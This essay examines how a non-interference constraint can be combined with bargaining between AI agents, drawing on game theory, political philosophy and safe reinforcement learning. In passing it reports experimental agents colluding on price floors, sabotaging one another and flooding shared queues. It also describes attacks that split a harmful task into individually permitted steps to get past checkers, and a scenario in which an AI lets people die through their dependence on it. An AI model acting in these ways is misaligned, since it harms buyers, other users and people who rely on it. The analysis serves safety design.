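# Non-interference as a hard constraint beneath bargaining between AI agents

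## What the layered design is

When several AI agents work in the same environment for different people, they can help, ignore or obstruct one another. In a layered design, the designer first rules out any plan that involves interference, meaning an action by which one agent damages, blocks or takes over what another is entitled to control. The agents then cooperate or bargain over the plans that remain. Because the ban comes first, no bargain, however profitable, can bring back a plan it ruled out.

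Such a design is needed when agents share code, machines and markets but serve different principals, the people or organisations they act for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals want different things. They distinguish three ways groups of agents fail: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete, as in a market.

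All three appear in experiments with current models. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, built four environments in which simulated users share something, such as a compute budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and some agents overrode other users' requests. One of the repairs was a plain prohibition that blocked agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. It fixed more failed group orders than running the task again did.

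Competition for a machine can go badly even when no agent means to harm another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that polled the system thirty times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

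The same experiments also show a limit of the layered design. Agents competing as sellers agreed on price floors by the third round once they had a private channel. A ban on interference between sellers would not have stopped them, because they did not interfere with one another and the cost of such a deal falls on buyers. The design addresses conflict and, through its second step, miscoordination, but outsiders need a separate rule or a place on the list of protected parties.

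### Two agents on one server

In a simple example, agents A and B share a server but work for different companies. Payoffs are in money, and the companies can pay each other to divide any joint earnings as they like. If the agents work separately, A earns 4 and B earns 2. If they cooperate and leave each other's files alone, they earn 10 in total. If they cooperate and A may also rewrite B's files, they earn 12 in total.

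If talks fail, each agent either carries on separately or locks the other out of the server. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B works separately | B locks A out |
|---|---|---|
| A works separately | 4, 2 | 0, 1 |
| A locks B out | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Locking the other agent out leaves an agent worse off. Acting alone, A drops from 4 to 3 and B from 2 to 1. Neither gains directly from a lockout, so the lock is useful only as a threat. Both lockouts and the rewriting of B's files count as interference.

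### The design as a formula

Researchers often model agents that share an environment as a Markov game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines a Markov game by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, a separate reward for each agent, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution over starting states. On the server, a state would record the file contents, queued jobs and access rights. An action might run a job, edit a file or change a permission.

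A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's action in each situation, possibly with some randomness, and a joint policy is one policy for each agent. The value of a joint policy to an agent is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from it. For example, the joint policy "both work separately" has a value of 4 to A and 2 to B.

In a Markov game, each agent has its own value, which depends on all the agents' policies, so there is no single number to maximise. Requiring an equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by departing alone, is not enough to determine the outcome, because a game can have many equilibria. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round and mutual defection gives each 1. Patient enough players can sustain almost any feasible pair of average payoffs above 1, including 4.3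 for one player and 1.01 for the other. A designer who wants a particular outcome needs a further rule to pick it.

The layered design combines such a rule with a limit on what the rule may pick. For two agents it reads:

> maximise (V₁(π) − d₁) × (V₂(π) − d₂) over joint policies π,
>
> subject to N₁(π) = 0 and N₂(π) = 0.

Here V₁(π) is the value of the joint policy π to agent 1, d₁ is what agent 1 gets if there is no agreement, and N₁(π) is the amount of interference that agent 1 commits against agent 2 under π. The symbols for agent 2 are defined the same way. The first line is the bargaining objective, which the agents use to choose among permitted joint policies. A joint policy is permitted if it satisfies the second line. The search covers only policies that give each agent at least what it would get without an agreement, because the product of two losses would also be positive.

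Both lines have precedents in machine learning. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the first, but maximises the logarithm of the product because the product itself is awkward for standard solvers. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) has a version of the second, in which agents maximise a collective reward subject to constraints that apply at each state.

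*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) describes a system with two layers. The first enforces a set of normative constraints, and the second then steers towards deals with higher joint welfare. The second layer raised welfare by 2.1 per cent on synthetic negotiations and by 3.0 per cent on a standard negotiation dataset. Every deal stayed individually rational (no party did worse than by walking away) as long as the weight on welfare was within a safe range. The gains are small, and the constraints cover the terms of a deal rather than what the parties may do to each other, so the system is a precedent only for the layered architecture.

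### Constraint, objective and lexical priority

An objective is something to get more of, while a constraint limits the ways of getting it. Philosophers call such a limit on an agent's conduct a side constraint. It rules out an action however large the gain, whereas a penalty deters the action only if the penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose the designer of the server replaces the constraint with a penalty for each time A rewrites B's files. Rewriting adds 2 to the total, so a penalty of 3 deters it but a penalty of 1 does not. If the gain later grows to 5, a penalty of 3 is no longer enough.

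This is lexical priority, an ordering in which no gain on a lower-ranked aim can justify any loss on a higher-ranked one. Dictionaries order words this way, using the second letter only to rank words that share the first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a robot that may refuse an order to take the car and fetch a coffee, because obeying would break the higher-ranked requirement not to kill. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes algorithms with which an agent learns to maximise a first reward, and then a second reward only among the policies that do best on the first.

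Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state this ordering as a "Safety First" axiom: any gamble with some chance of the unsafe outcome ranks below every gamble without that chance. No single reward number can represent such preferences, so the agent has to compare the probability of staying safe first, and expected reward only when those probabilities are equal. In their illustration, an agent gives up a large reward to take a safer route, and goes for the reward only from a position where both routes are equally safe. On a real server, almost any action carries a tiny risk to someone else's files, so an agent that followed the axiom strictly would spend its effort on reducing that risk before it did any work.

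A hard constraint and a lexical ordering select the same policy whenever some available policy avoids interference entirely. If every available policy interferes at least a little, the constraint rules them all out, while the ordering still selects the one that interferes least.

The difference between a constraint and a price is also smaller than the server example suggests, at least for some constraints. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyzes welfare guarantees written as linear inequalities, such as a floor under each person's welfare or a cap on the harm that anyone's participation imposes on others. With welfare floors, the best choice under the constraint is also the best choice without it, once the designer gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. The weight needed varies from case to case, so a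 designer who fixes it in advance has set a price, while one who lets it rise as far as the floor requires has in effect imposed a constraint.

### The disagreement point and the Nash solution

The d₁ and d₂ of the formula make up the disagreement point, the payoffs that the agents receive if they reach no agreement. The objective built on it comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, who asked how much each of two people should expect to gain from a chance to bargain. His answer, the Nash bargaining solution, is the outcome that maximises the product of the two gains over the disagreement point. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

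- no other available outcome is better for one side without being worse for the other;
- sides in identical positions gain equally;
- a change in the units of either side's utility leaves the outcome alone;
- if the chosen outcome survives when the set of options shrinks, it remains the choice.

Nash illustrated the rule with Bill and Jack, who can barter nine objects but have no money. The best trade gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, each in his own units of utility, so the product of their gains is 60. If the two can pay each other and value money alike, the rule simplifies to giving each the same money profit.

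Nash restricted his 1950 paper to situations in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Non-interference was therefore an assumption of the theory before anyone proposed it as a rule for AI agents. Critch (2022) explained in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that a fixed disagreement point makes sense only if something protects the position each side can walk away to.

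With the lockouts forbidden, the disagreement point on the server is (4, 2), which is what A and B earn separately. Permitted cooperation yields 10, a surplus of 4. If A takes x of the surplus, B takes 4 − x, and the product of their gains, x(4 − x), is largest at x = 2, where it equals 4. A therefore gets 4 + 2 = 6 and B gets 2 + 2 = 4. An equal split of the 10 would give A a gain of 1 and B a gain of 3, for a product of only 3.

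Other bargaining objectives include the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same share of the most it could have gained, and the egalitarian solution, which makes the smaller gain as large as possible. In the server example both also give (6, 4), because either agent could gain at most 4 and money moves freely between them. The rules can diverge when these conditions don't hold. For a pie divided between a risk-neutral party and a risk-averse one, Garrido-Merchán calculates that, under one plausible set of utilities, the risk-neutral party gets 66.7% under the Nash rule and 61.8% under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

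Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that principals may reasonably disagree about which bargaining rule is fair, and that agents trained separately on different rules can then fail to cooperate even though every agreement on offer would benefit both. The second layer therefore needs a bargaining objective that the agents share, or a way for them to settle on one.

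In this instance, the constraint also lowers each agent's payoff by 1, although it protects only B. If A could rewrite B's files, the surplus over (4, 2) would be 6, and the Nash rule would give (7, 5). If the best unrestricted bargain had not involved rewriting B's files, the fourth of Nash's conditions would have guaranteed that the constraint left both payoffs unchanged.

### Three positions

Defenders of the layered design accept that loss in return for a disagreement point that neither agent can worsen by threats. Advocates of pricing would rather charge A for the rewriting, so that interference goes ahead when it is worth more than the harm it does. A third camp doubts that limits or prices built into the agents will hold, and relies on outside institutions to enforce rules through monitoring and sanctions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as interference, for instance whether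 flooding a job queue belongs with locking an account, and whether the limit must hold in every run or only on average. It is also about whether the constraint leaves any useful action available, and whether agents respect the limit under pressure, given that Anthropic's agents sabotaged one another when their instructions clashed. Persuasion and the use of common resources during talks are also difficult cases, since either can shift a bargain without anyone changing a file. Someone also has to decide who may waive the protection, since B's company might be glad to let A rewrite its files if that brought the company 5 instead of 4.

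## The case for forbidding interference first and bargaining second

### Rights as limits on collective choice

The clearest philosophical statement of the layered design is in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. He was replying to Amartya Sen's proof that even modest individual rights can clash with a social ranking that respects unanimous preferences. In his view, people exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and a collective procedure then ranks only the alternatives that remain. If someone has the right to choose between New York and Massachusetts and settles in Massachusetts, the ranking excludes any plan that puts that person in New York. Likewise, on the server, a joint plan in which A rewrites B's files is excluded before any plans are compared.

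Nozick also distinguished obeying a constraint from minimising violations of it. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Fraser Institute, 2022) retells his example of a mob whose rampage would violate many people's rights. Someone could prevent the rampage by violating the rights of one innocent person. Minimising violations would mean sacrificing that person, but a side constraint forbids it because the person's rights limit what anyone may do to them, whatever happens elsewhere. By the same reasoning, A may not lock B out to stop two other agents from locking each other out.

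This does not settle how strict the limit must be. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, objects that Nozick moves from "to some extent" to "entirely" without justification. One can reject the goal of minimising violations and still hold that a right may be overridden when the stakes are high enough, and Nozick himself left open whether side constraints still hold in a catastrophe. Nozick's argument gives a designer a reason to remove options before ranking the rest, but an unconditional ban needs a further reason.

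Nozick later arranged ethics in layers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the first layer is an ethics of respect made up of negative rights, which are rights not to be treated in certain ways. He thought this was the only layer a society may enforce.

### Where a bargain may start

Removing options still leaves two parties to decide how to divide what they produce together, and the division depends on where they start. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tried to derive morality from a bargain among self-interested people, so he needed a starting point that did not result from force. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, quotes his reason: "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". For Gauthier, people already have rights before they bargain.

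He rejected two other starting points. The economist James Buchanan began from the outcome of non-cooperation, including whatever force the parties find worthwhile. The game theorist John Harsanyi began from the threat point, where each party does whatever most strengthens its bargaining position, even if it harms itself. On the server, Buchanan's baseline is (4, 2), the same as under a ban, because neither agent gains directly from a lockout. If lockouts did directly benefit the agents that imposed them, Buchanan's baseline would include them, as Harsanyi's already does.

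Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, describes Buchanan's case, in which two people each receive a fixed amount of one scarce good that falls from the sky. Each can spend effort taking the other's supply and guarding their own. Their efforts settle into a stable pattern, and both would gain from a treaty that ended the raiding. But if the treaty starts from that pattern, the better raider keeps receiving part of the other's supply after the raids stop.

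Gauthier replied that the victim would have no reason to keep such a treaty. The only sanction for breaking it is a return to raiding, which benefits nobody, so the threat is empty. Payment would also encourage others to raid first and negotiate afterwards. If lockouts improve the terms of the next agreement, every software agent likewise has a reason to acquire the means to lock others out before talks begin. The argument about empty threats is weaker because, as Torek observes, Gauthier's own theory of bargaining relies on the fear of failed talks to explain why anyone makes concessions.

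Without any limit on the starting point, the agreement may simply give "to each according to his threat advantage", as John Rawls put it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*). Gauthier's limit, which he called the proviso, is adapted from John Locke's requirement that anyone who takes land leave "enough, and as good" for others. It forbids improving one's own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. The baseline is the other party's absence, so A worsens B's situation if B would have done better without A, and A improves its own if it does better than it would have without B.

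### Threats and the disagreement point

Bargaining theory leads to a similar conclusion. Critch points out that a fixed disagreement point needs protection. Without that protection, what happens during talks can change the outcome each side faces if the talks fail. For example, someone who makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation may be arrested instead of going home.

To find that protection, Critch would first look for a physical boundary around each party, such as a cell membrane or a firewall. If there is none, a social convention may protect them instead. Without either, one can ask whether the parties would have agreed, before knowing which position they would occupy, to respect each other's boundaries. On the server, access controls are a physical boundary in this sense, and a non-interference constraint built into the agents works like a convention. Vladimir Nesov, commenting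 on Critch's post, pictured a world without secure protection as a series of bargains, in which each failure leads to another round with tighter boundaries.

John Nash had written about the same difficulty decades earlier. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he extended his 1950 theory of bargaining from a fixed disagreement point to situations in which threats matter. In *Profit-sharing in a collusive industry*, Osborne and Pitchik describe the extended theory as a two-stage procedure. The parties first announce what they will do if talks fail, then negotiate on the basis of those threats. Each party chooses its threat for its effect on the final payoff.

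When the parties can pay each other in money, the effect of the threats takes only a few lines to derive, as Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, show. Let a and b be the payoffs of A and B if talks fail, and let s be the most they can earn together. The surplus from agreement is s − a − b, and the Nash solution gives each side half of it on top of its disagreement payoff:

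> A's payoff = a + ½(s − a − b) = ½s + ½(a − b)
>
> B's payoff = b + ½(s − a − b) = ½s − ½(a − b)

Only the difference a − b affects the division, so A chooses the threat that maximizes it and B chooses the threat that minimizes it. Neither cares how much money a failure would destroy, as long as the other side loses more.

On the server, with rewriting still off the table, s is 10. The differences are:

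| | B works separately | B locks A out |
|---|---|---|
| A works separately | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| A locks B out | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

A raises the difference by 1 if it threatens a lockout, and B lowers it by 3 if it does the same, whatever the other agent does. Both therefore threaten lockouts, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the agents split the 10 as (5, 5). If the designer bars lockouts, the difference goes back to 2 and the split to (6, 4).

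The result doesn't depend on using Nash's rule. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows that the main theories of bargaining with threats, by Nash, Howard Raiffa, Reinhard Selten and others, all give the same answer for two fully informed players who can pay each other. The paper splits any such game into a cooperative part, in which each player receives half the total, and a competitive part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. On the server, the cooperative part gives each agent 5. The ban changes only the competitive part, which is worth 0 to A when both agents can threaten lockouts and 1 when neither can.

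This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that money is worth the same to both sides at any scale. In another comment on Critch's post, Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that this holds in the most important negotiations, where the stakes are too large for utility to increase in proportion to money.

The other is that agents can commit to their threats. Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which player 1 can either accept an outcome of (1, 5) or bring both players down to 0. If the players cannot make agreements, nobody believes the threat, because player 1 would lose its payoff of 1 by carrying it out. If they can bargain and commit, the threat moves the settlement from (1, 5) to (3, 3). When player 1 can lose a further 1 by carrying out the threat, the settlement becomes (2.5, 3.5), so a threat is worth less when the player making it loses more by carrying it out. B's lockout would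 also hurt B, which loses 1 if A keeps working. The threat has force only if A believes that B would carry it out, for example because B has installed a script that runs automatically when talks end.

### What the ban on lockouts buys, and for whom

In Nash's theory the parties always agree, so threats change how they divide the gains but destroy nothing, whereas real talks sometimes fail. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, built a model in which being tough wins a larger share but raises the risk of breakdown, and some risk remains even when both sides play their best strategies. Suppose talks on the server fail one time in five, whether or not the agents can threaten lockouts.

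| | Lockouts possible | Lockouts barred |
|---|---|---|
| If talks fail | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| If talks succeed | 5, 5 | 6, 4 |
| Expected payoffs | 4.0, 4.0 | 5.6, 3.6 |
| Expected total | 8.0 | 9.2 |

The ban raises the expected total by 1.2, because each failure now lowers the total by 4 instead of 10. This gain is the strongest practical argument for protecting the disagreement point, and it grows with the failure rate. It would shrink if the threat of a lockout scared the agents into agreeing more often. With lockouts allowed, talks could fail at most 8 per cent of the time to match the expected total of 9.2 under the ban.

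B, however, gets 3.6 under the ban instead of 4.0. A gains from the ban at every failure rate, but B gains only if talks fail more than a third of the time. Below that rate, B would vote against the ban even though it protects B from lockouts, because B's own lockout was its best bargaining tool.

The constraint is therefore not neutral. Without threats, the division depends on what each agent can earn alone, which favours the agent that needs the other less. By contrast, in Osborne and Pitchik's model of a cartel, where threats are possible, a small firm earns more per unit of capacity than a large one because it can break up the arrangement just as well. Whether a ban helps the stronger or the weaker side depends on which has the better threat. If only A could lock the other out, for example, its threat would produce a disagreement point of (3, 0) and a split of (6.5, 3.5), so B, the weaker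 side, would gain 0.5 from the ban.

Defenders can reply that A's extra 2 comes from A's own work, while B's extra payoff under threats comes from its power to stop that work. But this reply depends on the starting positions being fair. If A earns 4 alone because its company arrived first and reserved most of the memory, the ban preserves that advantage too. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on contractarianism makes the related point that only a fine line separates accepting bad terms under threat of violence from accepting them for fear of poverty.

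The argument from threats also supports only part of the constraint in the server example. Suppose the designer bans lockouts but lets A rewrite B's files as part of a deal. Successful talks then yield 12, and if one in five talks fails, the expected total is 10.8, compared with 9.2 under both bans and 9.6 under neither. Unless A could also threaten to rewrite the files, the reason to forbid rewriting has to come from elsewhere, such as Nozick's claim that some things are not available for others to use, however much they would gain.

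A designer could also try to keep threats out of the bargain without forbidding any action. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) suggests, for a certain class of games, that each party's disagreement payoff should be the best it can attain against the others' worst Pareto-optimal responses. A response is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Applied to the server, this rule gives (4, 2), because a lockout always leaves one agent worse off and the other no better off. But the rule only affects how the division is calculated. It doesn't stop the agents from locking each other out if talks fail, and a lockout that benefited the agent imposing it could still count in the calculation.

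### Whether the proviso supports a ban on interference

Gauthier argued that his proviso sets a starting point for bargaining and also gives people rights to their own powers, to the effects of their labour and eventually to exclusive property. Torek accepts the proviso but denies that these rights follow from it. On Torek's reading, people are free to use things but have little protection when others interfere with that use.

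The objection starts with the good that falls from the sky. If some of it lands on you by chance and I take it, I am no better off than if you had been absent, because I would then have found it on the ground. So I have not bettered myself through interaction with you, and the proviso doesn't forbid the taking.

Farming raises the same difficulty. If I cultivate the best land and you are left with poorer soil, you may take some of my crop without paying, up to the point where you are as well off as you would have been without me. Torek imagines a neighbour who is allergic to corn. She takes my corn and burns it on her own field for the minerals it drew from the soil. My labour created the corn, but she could have had the minerals if I had never been there.

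Even where the proviso protects the product of someone's work, it requires only full compensation, enough to leave the owner no worse off, and not the owner's consent. Gauthier tries to justify a right to exclude others with the case of Eve, who wants part of an island for her family alone. Torek answers that someone who takes Eve's produce and fully compensates her has not worsened her situation, so the proviso gives her no right to exclude that person. Torek thinks Nozick has the same problem. Nozick could define aggression to include interference with things that people are using, but then his principle would already contain the property rules he meant to derive from it.

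The objection has some uncomfortable results when applied to the server. If A has reserved memory that B could have used in A's absence, the proviso may let B take it back. It would also let A rewrite B's files without asking, as long as A made good B's loss, so it would work more like a compensation rule than a ban. A lockout alone might also be allowed, because A earns only 3 by locking B out. If A would earn 4 with B absent, it has harmed B without bettering itself. Gauthier's treatment of pollution answers this last case. He accepts that someone who pollutes a river and gains nothing from the neighbours downstream does not violate the proviso, but he requires compensation once the parties intend to trade, because the damage then improves the polluter's position in the market. A lockout during negotiations would improve A's position in much the same way.

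Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, find the proviso too weak in some cases and too strong in others. It allows someone to do great harm to others to avoid a slight loss. It also excuses a cruel slave owner whose slaves would be worse off without him because they would belong to someone even crueller. With many agents on one server, that excuse would often be available, because A could say that agent C would have locked B out if A had not.

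Their example of the proviso being too strong is a pair of competitive farmers. The better farmer enjoys outdoing his neighbour, and the neighbour would rather farm alone than come second. Farming well therefore betters the first farmer's situation by worsening his neighbour's, so under the proviso he would have to buy the right to continue. This gives the neighbour bargaining power he has done nothing to deserve. Gauthier excludes such cases by assuming that the parties take no interest in how others fare. Companies competing for the same customers do take an interest in how their rivals fare, so a designer could not rely on that assumption.

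These objections weaken the derivation of the ban more than the ban itself. Hubin and Lambeth still see a major attraction of Gauthier's theory in its starting bargaining from a position free of rights violations, and Torek allows that Gauthier's theory of bargaining could be applied to a different initial position. An operator can simply decide which files, quotas and permissions each agent gets, without deriving them from a principle about taking advantage. But the operator then has to justify that assignment, because the bargain will reproduce any advantages the assignment gives.

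### Whether a list of prohibitions could be enough

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, has proposed a constraint of this kind for a much larger problem, preventing advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* collects his statements on the subject from 2022 and 2023. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis supposes that people have a formal model of the world that predicts how events may unfold. It then holds that they can find a set of understandable features of those predicted histories, each scored at zero or below, with two properties:

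- if all the scores stay near zero, there is a high probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe;
- it is feasible, with high probability, to keep them at zero using technology within scientific reach.

Davidad compares this to protecting someone's hearing, which one can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. According to *Safety First*, a post he endorsed, the hypothesis would make it possible to formalise safety separately from people's other values.

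Most of the features would record violations of boundaries, which davidad hopes to define statistically as Markov blankets. This makes the protection narrow. According to an explanation of his plan quoted in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, it could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, because a cancer grows inside the boundary that the AI has to respect.

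Davidad's "night watchman" is an AI powerful enough to prevent any rival from overruling it. It gives its citizens, human or AI, a baseline of security and does nothing else. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the night watchman would stop those AIs from going to war. Davidad accepts that a single failure of its robustness would be disastrous. The night watchman's utility function is a minimum over all citizens, counting both violations of their boundaries and any shortfall in their basic access to natural resources.

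The name echoes Nozick's minimal state, but the utility function departs from Nozick. An AI that maximises it tries to reduce violations, so it could cross one citizen's boundary slightly to prevent a worse breach of another's. Nozick meant his mob example to exclude this trade. The post that collects davidad's statements also contains an objection to giving an AI the task of minimising violations.

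A commenter in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* rejected the approach, arguing that no finite set of rules could ensure existential safety. The commenter gave three examples. A surgeon rightly cuts into a patient. Killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right by most people's standards. And without crossing anyone's boundary, an AI could automate the entire economy, wait until people could no longer run it themselves, and then stop maintaining the systems that keep them alive.

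The surgeon and assassin examples show that a ban on crossing boundaries can forbid too much, but not that it leaves people in danger. The reply in the same discussion answers the surgeon example by pointing to the patient's consent. The assassin example remains unsettled there, because allowing violations that prevent more violations would bring back the trade-offs the rule was supposed to avoid.

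The automated economy is the serious case, because everyone dies even though the AI obeys the rule. It shows that a list of forbidden intrusions needs to address dependence. It does not refute the hypothesis, which says only that some set of features would make catastrophe unlikely, and the commenter offers no proof that every finite set must fail. The reply in the discussion is that an AI that promised to support people and then stopped would be stealing from them, but an AI that had made no promise could still stop without breaking the rule. Davidad's guarantee of natural resources would help a little, though people who no longer know how to farm would need more than land.

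## How the two layers are built in learning systems

A designer must choose where to apply a non-interference constraint to learning agents. A filter can check each action just before an agent takes it. Training can teach the agents to minimise interference, and to pursue payoffs only among the policies that do so. A checker can also inspect a complete negotiated plan before anyone carries it out. The agents then use the bargaining objective to choose among the options that remain.

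### Filtering each action

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, researchers call a safety filter a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds one from a model of the environment and a safety rule. On the server, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The operator writes a model of the server, with its possible states, the actions open to each agent and the chance of each result.
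2. The operator states the rule, for example that neither agent may change the other's files or permissions.
3. For every action in every state, a program computes the risk of a violation.
4. At each step, the shield removes the actions whose risk exceeds a threshold.
5. The agent picks one of the remaining actions, collects its reward and updates its policy.

The shield removes both lockouts and A's rewriting of B's files, so the agents reach the (6, 4) split.

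For agents built on language models, a checker can instead reject a forbidden action and make the model generate another. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this by comparing each proposed action with written rules. In tests on retail and airline customer service, the system raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100%. The share of tasks completed without breaking a rule rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. The 100% covers only the rules that people had written down.

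Shields work from the start of training. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) trained pairs of agents to reach targets on a small grid. The shielded agents never collided, while unshielded agents did, even when collisions reduced their reward. But two equally safe shields can differ greatly in how much they let agents do. When two agents moved at random on a crowded grid, they collided in 73% of runs without a shield and never with one. With a cautious shield, both agents reached their targets in only 5% of runs, compared with 27% without a shield. With a more permissive shield, both reached their targets in 93% of runs.

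Separate shields for separate agents can also rule out useful cooperation. Suppose the joint work on the server needs a job that fills the memory, and everything crashes if both agents run one at once. If A's shield must guard against anything B might do, it has to make A wait, and B's shield has to make B wait for the same reason. Neither agent ever runs the job, so they lose the surplus of 4.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) recovers such options by giving the agents matching obligations. B's shield makes B wait, so A's shield can let A start. In one of the paper's test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. Without obligations, the shields had to keep the runner away from the doors. Once the holders had to stay on their plates until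 the runner reached the goal, the runner's shield could let it through.

A shield also has to work when its information is out of date, for instance if B's permissions changed a moment ago. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to delayed observations and tests them in a driving simulator.

### Interference spread over several steps

Suppose the server accepts twenty sessions at a time, and A opens them one after another. A filter that checks only for changes to B's files and permissions allows every request. Once A holds all twenty sessions, B cannot log in, so A has locked B out without taking any forbidden action. If only A can threaten to do this, it gains the same bargaining advantage as from an open lockout.

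The filter failed because it did not account for what the earlier steps had built up. A shield whose model counted open sessions would have refused the twentieth. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in defences that evaluate one action at a time, which an attacker can exploit by dividing a harmful task into permissible pieces. One remedy is to simulate possible futures before each step, but in the paper's test this added 6.7 seconds to a step that took the agent 3.9 seconds. The paper's own method checks the agent's internal activity for signs of danger and adds at most 0.56 seconds.

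Another remedy is to check the whole history. In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an action passes only if the agent's past actions, followed by the new one, could be the start of a permitted sequence. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A simple list of allowed tools would have to include sending money, so a hijacked agent could send any amount to anyone. Sapien requires the agent to read the transaction history first, and then lets it pay only a sender and an amount that appear there.

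Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. Under that assumption, Sapien's rules blocked 93–95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62–85% on another with longer tasks, where a list of allowed tools blocked about half as many. These attacks came from outsiders rather than rival agents, but a filter that protects B from A also blocks only the sequences its rules describe. On the server, for example, someone would have to think of limiting the number of sessions. Sapien also does not guarantee that the agent finishes its task.

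### Learning to interfere as little as possible

With lexicographic reinforcement learning, an agent can learn from experience which behaviour interferes least. One algorithm by Skalse and colleagues keeps a separate estimate of each future total for every action in every state. For the layered design, the totals would be interference and payoff. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Find the action with the lowest expected interference.
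2. Keep every action whose expected interference is within a small tolerance of that.
3. Take the kept action with the highest expected payoff, or occasionally a random action in order to explore.
4. Observe the result and update both estimates.

The agent needs the tolerance because exact ties are rare. It estimates its scores from a limited number of noisy trials, so two harmless actions might score 0.0012 and 0.0009. Without a tolerance, the agent would always take the second, even if the first had ten times the payoff, and payoffs would hardly ever affect its choices.

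The proof that the algorithm finds the right policy requires the tolerance to be smaller than the smallest true difference between any two actions' scores. Designers generally cannot know that difference in advance. If they set the tolerance too high, the agent accepts real interference. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) illustrates this with three actions:

| Action | Expected violation | Expected reward | Chosen if the tolerance is |
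|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 | below 0.2 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 | at least 0.2 but below 1 |
| b | 1 | 20 | 1 or more |

If the agents on the server can randomise, they will interfere as much as the tolerance allows, even though the designer meant it to absorb estimation errors. Rewriting B's files with probability p causes p expected acts of interference and raises the expected total from 10 to 10 + 2p. With a tolerance of 0.05, they do best by rewriting the files in one run out of twenty, for an average total of 10.1.

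This allowance can build up, because the algorithm applies the tolerance at every decision. Skalse and colleagues prove that in the long run the loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance and γ the discount factor. If τ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 1, equivalent to one whole act of interference.

In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set the tolerance to zero by default and apply the priority to each small update of the policy. Their algorithm finds the change that would most improve the lower-ranked aim, then makes the closest change that does not, to a first approximation, worsen any higher-ranked aim. Some updates work only on the higher-ranked aims, so that learning on those aims does not stall.

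In one task, an agent had to get around an obstacle to reach a goal. The new method reached the goal and avoided the obstacle. Two earlier methods, one of them from Skalse and colleagues, earned more reward for reaching the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. The new method fell slightly short of a perfect score for staying on the map because the agent was still exploring at random.

In both approaches, the agents have to learn what to avoid. The convergence proof of Skalse and colleagues assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so A would have to rewrite B's files many times while learning to leave them alone. An operator would therefore train the agents on a copy of the server.

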